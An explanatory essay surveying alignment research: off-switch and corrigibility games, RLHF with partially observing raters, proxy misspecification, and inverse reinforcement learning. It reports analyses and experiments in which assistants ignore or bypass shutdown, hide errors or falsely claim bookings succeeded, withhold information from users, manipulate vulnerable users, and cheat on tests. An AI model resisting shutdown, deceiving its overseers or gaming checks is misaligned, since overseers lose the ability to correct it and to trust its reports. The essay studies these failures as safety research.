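*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an assistant that would pass this kind of check and still be dangerous. The assistant confuses two actions, a good one and a bad one, and so predicts the human's orders perfectly. Once the trial period ends, it always carries out the bad action, so if the good action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

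Carey's main example is a programmer's sign error. The assistant can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one, which is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. In 10% of cases the programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so if θ = 1, the assistant values the risky action at 54 instead of −50.

The faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it values that action at either 2 or 54, and both are greater than 1. In 5% of games, the assistant is faulty and θ = 1. These games reduce the average result by 2.5, and since no game can bring in more than 2, the human loses on average. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty assistant calculates that switching off is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 2. It may make this mistake even after learning θ perfectly from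 the human's orders, because the error is in the formula that turns θ into a reward, and the assistant treats that formula as certain.

If the designers hard-wire the assistant to obey the switch, the human can play it safe and earn 0.9 on average, getting 1 from a working assistant and 0 from a faulty one. But if the assistant can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, a faulty one takes it, and the human loses again. Carey concludes that the switch should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it.

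The proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is correct, but Carey's objection to relying on it is strong. Because the proof assumes that nothing in the system has gone wrong, it doesn't cover the cases in which people most need an off switch.

### More rounds, and a price for asking

The original game ends after a single decision, so an assistant that switches off gives up only that one action. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 per round and the other +1. The assistant proposes the first action, and the human tells it to switch off. The assistant correctly infers that this action is bad, but 99 rounds remain and the other action might be good. Its best policy is therefore to ignore the command, do nothing for the moment and propose the second action in the next round.

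Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes the problem by letting the human reject the proposal without ending the game. A rational human who wants the second action will now say "wait", and will say "switch off" only if nothing the assistant could do is worth having. The assistant therefore has no reason to resist being switched off.

The model so far also assumes that questions take none of the human's time or patience. In the hotel example, waiting beat booking by 4 when the assistant was 60% sure, by 1 at 90% and by 0.1 at 99%. The assistant asks only if this gain exceeds the burden of the question. If the time and irritation of each question reduce the human's payoff by 0.5, the assistant asks at 90% and books without asking at 99%. Few people would complain, since a household robot that asked permission before touching each mug would be useless.

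People are bad at judging long, branching plans, so human error, e, rises with the length of the plan. Breaking the plan into small steps should reduce e, but it multiplies the number of questions. Small steps aren't always easy to judge either. A commenter on the post points out that nobody could safely approve an assistant's internet traffic one bit at a time.

Freedman and Gleave conclude that small, reasonable changes to the game can break the result. They find the failures somewhat reassuring, because in their examples the disobedient assistant mostly pauses or looks for more information and is unlikely to go ahead with the action the human rejected. This is true of the 100-round game, where the assistant's beliefs are accurate, but not of Carey's game, where the faulty assistant ignores the switch and the human loses 50.

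### Listening without obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their proof to a well-known theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Neth criticizes the comparison in two ways.

First, the theorem covers only decision-makers who maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. A designer might prefer an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that works with ranges of probability when evidence is scarce. Both kinds can turn down free information, and a very cautious assistant may do so in case it is misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also so hard to compute that a sensible assistant should allow for getting it wrong, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that information is worth having.

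The second argument applies to an ordinary assistant. Neth returns to a hotel example of Russell's. This time the assistant thinks that u is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so there is a 90% chance that the human would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40, and deferring to a human whose answer is always right is worth 40.5. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, because of a bad phone line, a white lie or self-deception, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

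With ε at 2%, this assistant loses nothing by asking, as long as it can ignore the answer. If the human says no, Bayes' rule gives an 84% chance that they don't want the hotel. But booking it loses only 5 on average if they don't want it and gains 45 on average if they do, so the expected value of booking is still about +2.8, and the assistant books the hotel. Once the assistant thinks people might give the wrong answer, it can value what they say without doing it.

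Neth grants that an assistant should sometimes overrule people, as with the toddler, but only if its beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would no longer have to write down the right reward function. If deference depends on the assistant's prior, they have to write down the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard. How much this matters depends on the size of the mistake. An unwanted hotel room is a nuisance, but the same reasoning could lead a confident assistant to make a permanent change to the climate without permission.

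### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede an important limitation at the end of their paper. In their game, the assistant can learn about u only from whether the human presses the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

In the first hotel example, suppose the assistant can read the human's old travel emails, which point to the wrong answer with probability d. Deciding from the emails is worth 6 − 10d, and asking is worth 6 − 10e. The assistant uses whichever source is more accurate, so it defers to the human only while the human is the better source. If it expects to have a better source later, it has a reason to avoid being off then.

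Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this into an objection to the whole approach, under the name *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and records an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

The essay uses a deliberately silly example, in which an assistant thinks that humans want the universe filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and gives each a probability of one third. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The assistant now has a reason to let itself be switched off, because the humans know which of the remaining goals is right and will pursue it themselves. But it would do better to resist, find out the humans' favourite colour and, if it is red, make red paperclips. The assistant had a reason to cooperate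 only because it was unsure about the colour, which it can settle with one question, and it never doubted that humans wanted either paperclips or staples.

Russell replies that nobody should build an assistant that gives every other goal a probability of zero. An assistant with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Staying switched on to observe is itself an action, so the assistant should propose it first unless it is certain to be harmless. Russell argues that even if the prior excluded the exact truth, an assistant whose goal was 0.1% off would still give people at least 99.9% of what a perfect one could, far more than they would achieve alone.

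Yudkowsky answers that an assistant can stop deferring before it is certain. He argues that it stops once it expects no further evidence to be worth collecting, and then acts on the average of what it still believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a small result showing that some doubts do survive observation. If an assistant interprets people as if they were acting alone, seeing an action that is optimal under two goals can't make it certain of one of them, however rational the human is. For example, someone who wants tea and someone who wants coffee both start by filling the kettle. Yudkowsky's larger claim is that any learning rule anyone can currently write down would end with an average far from what humans value.

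Rohin Shah offers a different reply. He argues that we lose nothing we should want when a well-specified assistant refuses to switch off. If its reward space and its model of human behaviour are right, it will have spent as long as necessary learning what people want before doing anything drastic. If it then ignores a command, the command was a mistake. In the hotel example, an assistant with perfectly reliable emails gets the human 6, the same as one that asks a perfectly rational human and more than one that asks a human who errs.

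Shah's argument assumes that the true reward function is among those the assistant considers, and that its model of humans is accurate enough for the evidence to lead it to that function. He agrees that nobody knows how to arrange this, and he doesn't regard the assistance game as a solution to alignment. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the learning rule leads to a bad result, and that the assistant can collect the evidence while it resists being switched off. So Shah is mostly describing a correctly specified assistant, and Yudkowsky a misspecified one. The essay traces the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Russell to much the same question of whether the assistant can end up with a wrong model of what humans want that nobody can correct.

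On the off switch, Yudkowsky has the better argument. Uncertainty about the goal does not protect people from an error in how the assistant learns it. In Carey's example, a single flipped sign turned −50 into +54, so it isn't safe to assume that a small mistake in the specification leads to a small loss, and Russell's 99.9% figure depends on that assumption. It is still unclear how likely such errors are, and an assistant that learns from everything people say and do has a great deal of evidence that they don't want to be turned into paperclips. Adam Gleave describes a milder case in a comment on his post with Freedman. An assistant convinced that you love vanilla ice cream hears you ask for chocolate and decides that you are embarrassed about your plain tastes.

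### When the assistant knows something the human doesn't

In all these versions, the human knows everything the assistant knows about the situation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption, so each player may see something the other doesn't. It still assumes that the human is rational, both players want the same thing, asking is free and there is one round.

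In their main example a human asks the assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant writes a piece of code that turns out to be either legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

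| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A human on version 1.0 expects an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and says no. A human on version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and says yes. The average payoff across both versions is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for the human's decision on modern code. The average payoff for legacy code is then (3 − 1)/2 = 1. For modern code, the human says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, so the average is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The overall average is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues prove that no pair of policies does better. So the best assistant for a perfectly rational human sometimes bypasses the off switch, which never happens in the original game.

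Part of the gain comes from what the human can now learn when the assistant waits. If the assistant always waited, the human would learn nothing from it. When it waits only for modern code, a human who gets the question knows what kind of code it is. If the assistant could say "this is legacy code", the human could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that if the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits, and that if the human can tell the assistant everything, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits.

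It would be natural to guess that anything that narrows the gap makes the assistant defer more. This is false, and a second version of the example shows why. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system, and the code is equally likely to be of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

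In this example, giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less. At first the human can see only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the assistant always to wait and for the human to say yes only on 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the human can see the whole number and the assistant still always waits, the human says yes on 1.1 and 2.0, and the average rises to 7/6. But if the assistant runs type A code without asking and waits only for type B, the average is 4/3, because together they run the code in every case except the one that loses 5. To identify that case, the human needs to see the full version number and know that the code is type B, which the assistant reveals by waiting.

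Garber and colleagues find the same reversal in other cases. The assistant may wait less when it has less information, when it can send the human more messages but still can't say everything, or when the human can send it fewer messages. More information or a richer channel never lowers the payoff under the best joint plan, but it can make a new plan possible, and that plan may involve more waiting or less.

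These plans require the human to work out what the assistant's silence means, which is demanding. The paper therefore also considers a human who infers nothing from being asked. The reversals still occur, and giving this human more information can now lower the payoff, so an assistant might do better by keeping the human less informed.

Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in the model may leave out some of what people care about. An assistant that avoids the off switch to maximise that payoff may then be doing harm, even though its plan is by definition the best one for the human within the model. Their results are a reason not to rely on shared goals and rationality alone, and some designs don't. For example, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference above the task in the assistant's objectives. The proofs of the reversals each use an example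 built for the purpose. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice, so nobody yet knows whether telling people more about what an assistant is doing would usually make it defer less.

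## What do formal models reveal about learning from human feedback?

In RLHF, raters compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the assistant towards the ones they prefer. If the raters see everything the assistant does and are Boltzmann-rational, enough comparisons reveal how much they prefer any course of action to any other, and therefore which policy is best. Formal models can show what goes wrong when one of these assumptions is false.

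### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only a log of what the assistant did. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer the log with the higher expected reward, but the training algorithm treats each choice as a judgement of what really happened. With unlimited data, the algorithm learns a reward for how good the work looks to the rater and selects the policy that looks best.

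In the main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Installing the driver is worth 1. Installing CUDA adds 10, a failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the error message subtracts another 1. The attempt succeeds half the time. If only the driver installation appears in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there (worth 1) or tried CUDA and hid the failure (worth −5). A rater who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2.

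| What happened | True total | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Attempt failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Attempt failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |

An assistant that shows its errors scores 3.5 on average, and the rater estimates this correctly. One that hides them scores only 3 on average but appears to the rater to score 4.5, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors. This changes only if the rater thinks a driver-only log has more than a 5/6 chance of concealing a failure.

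More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. A rater who is 90% sure that a driver-only log conceals a failure values that log at −4.4. The same rater accurately values an attempt to install CUDA with errors left visible, which averages −2.5. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to attempt the installation even though it will probably fail.

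In the first failure, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, the learned policy looks better than the truly best policy and makes the rater overestimate it by more on average. In the second, *overjustification*, the learned policy reduces the rater's underestimation but earns less true reward. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and no policy that looks best is truly best, the learned policy must show at least one of these failures.

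The reason is simple bookkeeping. On average,

apparent reward = true reward + overestimation − underestimation.

If a policy looks better than the best one but earns less, then either overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down.

The result depends on the rater not knowing the assistant's policy. An ideal Bayesian rater who knew the policy exactly would judge it correctly on average, even from an empty log. Real raters don't have that knowledge, and Lang and colleagues consider Boltzmann rationality an optimistic assumption about them.

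An obvious remedy is to build the rater's limited view into the training algorithm. In four simulated settings where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy, this correction found the right one in three, though Lang and colleagues consider one of those successes luck. It failed in the first CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages are on or off, so the algorithm can infer only an average value for the two from the rater's choices. A reward function that puts an enormous value on succeeding with error messages off can fit the data perfectly, and more comparisons won't rule it out.

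The correction also requires knowing what each rater believes after seeing each log. If the data leave no ambiguity about the reward, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward. But a developer would first have to show that no ambiguity remains, and people's beliefs about a long log are hard to write down.

### An assistant that shares the human's goal

In the CUDA example, training gives the assistant the wrong reward function. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant with the right one would still hide things. They use an assistance game in which each player may see only part of the situation.

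Sharing a goal does help with error messages. Suppose an installation works half the time, and the human must then decide whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human skips it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only when the installation worked and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on. The human here uses the log to decide what to do next, whereas Lang and colleagues' rater uses it only to give a grade.

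Emmons and colleagues define an *observation-interfering* action as one that gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world would. An assistant never needs such an action if the human can see everything it sees. But suppose a human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can see which ones work with the machine's other software. If four versions are available and only one works, a human choosing at random from the full list is right 25% of the time, but is right every time if the assistant deletes the other three from the list.

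It seems odd to call this interference, and Emmons and colleagues offer a second definition that accounts for what the human knows about the assistant's policy. If the human knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, they learn something from the short list that they wouldn't learn from the full one. There is always a best pair of policies without interference in this second sense. The assistant could also tell the human which version works, and Emmons and colleagues prove that a free and unlimited channel to the human removes the need to hide anything. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them. In the off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, a similar gap in knowledge gave the assistant a reason to bypass the human.

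Their next example is more worrying. A human is choosing between two computers, both suited to ordinary processing. Later, the assistant will have to choose for the human between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics, and it doesn't know which the human prefers. So it makes one of the first two computers look like a graphics machine and watches which one the human picks. The human cares only slightly about the real choice, so the trick does little harm and teaches the assistant something useful, but most people would still call it lying. The assistant would have no reason to do this if the two could send each other messages freely, though Emmons and colleagues are interested in assistants that make too many decisions to ask about each one.

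Human error can also give the assistant a reason to withhold information. A human has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show a summary that says which is better, or a manual that also says by how much. With β = 1, the results are:

| What the human reads | Chance of choosing correctly | Average payoff |
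|---|---|---|
| Summary | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual | 73% if the better setting is worth 1, 99.9% if it is worth 7 | 3.86 |

So the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual. The simulated human chooses badly after reading it because the manual sometimes reveals that little is at stake, and a Boltzmann-rational human makes more mistakes when the stakes are small. Emmons and colleagues' intuition is that people are more likely to misread a long document, but the calculation doesn't include length. Someone who always picks the better setting once they know which it is would lose nothing by reading the manual. This example is therefore weaker evidence about real people than the version list example, which holds even for a perfectly rational human.

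Emmons and colleagues simulated a human choosing among five products to see how these incentives trade off. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers, one that the human sees and one that the assistant may see. The assistant can hide products from the human. When the assistant had no information, each product it hid reduced the average payoff. The more the assistant knew, the more products it was best to hide. When the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for the human.

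### An objective that leaves something out

Even if everyone can see everything, the stated objective may leave out things people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of attributes, and the human wants more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between them. The assistant's objective, or *proxy*, includes only some of them, and the assistant keeps changing the world to raise its proxy score.

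Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The human values their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is hardest of all. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being and raises revenue and engagement equally:

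| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together. After the halfway point, the proxy keeps rising but the true value falls, leaving the human worse off than at the start. A designer who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy was working well.

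The loss in this example is limited, because pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The loss can be unlimited only if giving up more of an attribute always frees something for the others. Suppose revenue and well-being trade one for one, and a level of x in either is worth −2^(−x). When both are at zero, the total is −2. Moving five units from well-being to revenue makes it about −32, and moving ten makes it about −1,024. Extra revenue can never add more than 1, while each further unit of well-being lost does twice as much harm as the one before.

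Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for every fixed proxy that omits an attribute, under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, which is usually true when people benefit less and less from having more of one thing. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If well-being in the second example can't go below −5, the damage stops at about 32. The theorem also concerns an assistant that keeps going until its proxy score is as high as it can get. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore cites the paper among works on reducing risk by limiting how strongly a system optimises.

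The paper derives two remedies. The first holds the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is safe but may achieve nothing. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of resources, so revenue and engagement can't rise, and the true value stays at 16. It is also unclear how an assistant could avoid affecting things nobody has listed.

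The second remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the human names the attributes that would currently bring the most extra value per unit of resources. At the start of the example, these are revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, no attribute is a better use of resources than any other, and the human stops the assistant at a true value of 20, the best possible. This works only if the assistant changes the world slowly compared with how often the human steps in, and gives up an omitted attribute only to gain something in the proxy. Without the second condition, the assistant might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the human's only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

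Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in general, not just in this example. In each round, the assistant adjusts the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value and holds the rest fixed. But updating the proxy works only if the human can observe the state of every attribute. The rater in Lang and colleagues' model can't, and would keep approving a recommender that had learned to make well-being look fine.

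An objective can also fail even if it leaves nothing out. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate state on the way to the real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward once but is followed by a long stretch without reward, so the policy with the highest average reward stays in the intermediate state forever.

### What happened in trained models

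Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by language models. They wrote roughly 128,000 opening prompts for four kinds of conversation: therapy, booking a trip or a ticket, advice on a risky decision, and politics. In each round of training, they treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down.

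The booking conversations closely resemble the CUDA example. The booking tool returns an error the user can't see, and users give low ratings when the model mentions it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. This is what deceptive inflation would look like in a chatbot, although Williams and colleagues did not calculate the rater's over- and underestimation. The evidence for overjustification is weaker and comes from Lang and colleagues' own simulations.

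Other results went beyond the theory, which can't represent an assistant that treats people differently because Lang and colleagues assume a single rater. In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. When both groups opened with identical messages and the model could tell them apart only by talking to them, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

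One attempted fix, mixing in standard safety data up to 75% of the total, had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

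The experiment used simulated users, not real ones. Some of the set-up is also artificial, since the booking tool always fails and the users who take a harmful risk have a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards. The experiment shows that models can learn these strategies through ordinary training when feedback rewards them, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen in a real product. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues with real evaluators, in which RLHF made language models better at misleading people about factual and coding questions. That makes it hard to attribute the effect only to the use of simulated users.

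Evidence from 2026 shows that newer models also exploit imperfect checks, though mostly automated ones. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting them to cheat. All five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when asked about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. The institute counted a model as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the task's permitted scope. It treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

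The security startup Gray Swan has published cheating rates for many models across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says models often learn to cheat in training, when they earn rewards for passing a check without doing the task. The formal models describe this same gap between a score and its purpose. However, the tracker measures finished models, so it can't show which part of training produced the habit. None of the three theories predicts cheating rates, and the wide range suggests that a developer's choices make a large difference.

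### Which came first

The three failures have different histories. For raters with a partial view, an observation came before the theory. Lang and colleagues mention a case from 2017 in which human evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand. Their theory explained how such errors shape what a system learns, and defined two kinds of failure, one of which is deceptive inflation. Wen's and Williams's chatbot experiments came later in the same year as the theory, so deceptive inflation is the closest thing here to a successful prediction. However, Williams and colleagues cite partial observability as only one of several reasons why feedback can mislead.

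Critics had long blamed engagement-driven recommenders for clickbait, misinformation and addiction when Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wrote their paper, which cites these harms as its motivation. The paper added the conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective leads to unlimited loss. These conditions are much harder to check than the harms, because nobody can list everything that people value about a video site or measure how far each item could fall.

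Emmons and colleagues' prediction has no such record. Their only experiment is the simulated choice among five products, and they leave tests with people to future work. Such tests would be worth running because chatbots already search the web and show users only a summary. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because the user sees the same summary whether the chatbot left something out to filter helpfully or to cover up a mistake.

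It is unclear whether any developer changed its training because of this work. The papers recommend letting raters see more, not training directly on users' ratings, and revising objectives regularly, but none of them reports a company that did so. The low cheating rates of some recent models don't prove that the work had an effect, because a developer could have achieved them by fixing loopholes one at a time as they turned up.

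## What happens when the model of the human is wrong?

An assistant that learns from what people do needs a human model to infer what they want from their behaviour. Lang and colleagues' rater and Carey's programmer each gave an assistant the wrong reward function, but someone who knew the right human model could have corrected the error. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an assistant cannot find the right human model from behaviour alone, however much of it the assistant observes.

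### Three explanations of one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The assistant has to work out both parts from the behaviour alone.

Suppose Mia drinks tea on workdays and coffee at weekends. Here are three explanations:

| Mia's planner | Her reward on workdays | Her reward at weekends |
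|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the drink with the highest reward | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea 0, coffee 1 |
| Anti-rational: picks the drink with the lowest reward | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Tea 0, coffee −1 |
| Follows the rule "tea on workdays, coffee at weekends" whatever the rewards are | Tea 0, coffee 0 | Tea 0, coffee 0 |

All three predict exactly what Mia does, but they differ on what an assistant should do on Monday morning. It should make tea if she is rational and coffee if she is anti-rational, and if she has no preferences it doesn't matter. Watching her for longer won't help, because the assistant is already assumed to know exactly what she would do in every situation. Asking her won't settle it either, because her answer is just more behaviour, and an anti-rational Mia would give the wrong one.

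Every possible reward function fits the human's behavior, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behavior anyway. So whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running any explanation that fits Mia gives back her rule, so no explanation can be much shorter than the rule. Each explanation in the table is the rule plus a line or two of code, such as "give 1 to whatever the rule picks", so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

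The true account of Mia is probably longer because it has to include the size of each of her biases, which are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true account is longer but don't prove it. They do prove, for any reasonable programming language, that simplicity can't distinguish the true account from one with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. Adding the signs takes a few characters and changes no prediction.

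The assistant therefore needs *normative assumptions*, or assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these already, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do. Another option is to look inside the planner. Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think her cards are better than his. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it based the call on the cards or on Bob's manner. For a human Alice, we would first have to know what the activity in her brain represents.

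The result is less damaging than it sounds, because we can reject the anti-rational Mia by assuming only that people usually get more of what they want than they would by chance. Few people would hesitate to assume this. But it isn't enough to identify her biases, which the assistant still needs to model.

### How much error is too much?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors the common human models tolerate when the assistant has unlimited data. An error counts as tolerable if the learned reward function still has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it also ranks all the other policies correctly.

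A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error by either standard. It treats every action as a best choice, so if Mia picks up the wrong jar one morning, the model implies that she likes coffee as much as tea.

Assuming Boltzmann rationality works much better. An assistant that assumes it can identify the best policies as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. Suppose a man likes soup best, then pasta, then salad, but the salad counter is by the door. He takes soup 50% of the time, salad 30% and pasta 20%. The assistant correctly infers that soup is his favourite, but it also wrongly infers that he prefers salad to pasta, so it orders him salad when there is no soup.

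To get the whole ranking right, the model can be wrong only about β, the person's reliability. In the earlier queue example, with β = 1, each minute of waiting cost the shopper 1 unit. An assistant that assumes β = 2 infers a cost of half a unit from the same behaviour. It halves every other reward too, so the order stays the same. (With only a few observations, a wrong β does matter, because an assistant that overestimates it becomes too sure too soon.)

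None of the standard models can guarantee that the assistant will identify even the best policies correctly if it is wrong about how actions change the world, or about γ, the person's discount factor for later rewards. This is a problem because studies of how people discount the future give a wide range of estimates. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would at least give a similar result, but their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that this isn't guaranteed either. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is off by any amount, nobody can guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward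 function and the true one will be below 0.5.

A tiny error in the discount factor γ can do this. Suppose Mia doesn't care whether she walks home through the park or along the road, and the assistant assumes γ = 0.91. It could explain her indifference with a reward of −9,100 for entering the park and 10,000 for leaving it one step later, which cancel out because 0.91 × 10,000 = 9,100. But if her true γ is 0.90, the same rewards add up to 9,000 − 9,100 = −100. An assistant that planned with these rewards and the correct γ would try very hard to keep her out of the park.

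This explanation is absurd, and a sensible designer would rule out huge rewards that cancel. Skalse and Abate agree that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which one bad pair of reward functions breaks the guarantee. Restricting the possible reward functions may restore the guarantee, provided the true reward function is still among them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to wider classes of human model.

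Their most dramatic theorem shows that, for a broad class of human models, including Boltzmann rationality, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can almost reverse the inferred ranking. This result calls for some caution, because the distance measure ignores how much is at stake, and a large distance doesn't always mean a large loss. Suppose Mia takes the park 50.1% of the time but the assistant records 49.9%. It will wrongly conclude that she prefers the road, but she barely cares which she takes, so she loses almost nothing.

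### Learning the biases from data

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An assistant that knows people underemphasize how long tasks take will understand why the student was late. An assistant that instead assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasure may conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

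Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead of guessing the bias. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues still needed some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers know the person's reward function in some of the tasks.

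The researchers tested this on random mazes with rewards on seven squares. Twelve programs stood in for people: an optimal one, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each of these six. A neural network learned to imitate the planner, and they then worked backwards through the network to infer the rewards. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would collect by using the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum.

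| What the algorithm assumed about the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 3% |

The last row roughly matches what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without the assumption that people are good at getting what they want, the algorithm learned almost nothing useful.

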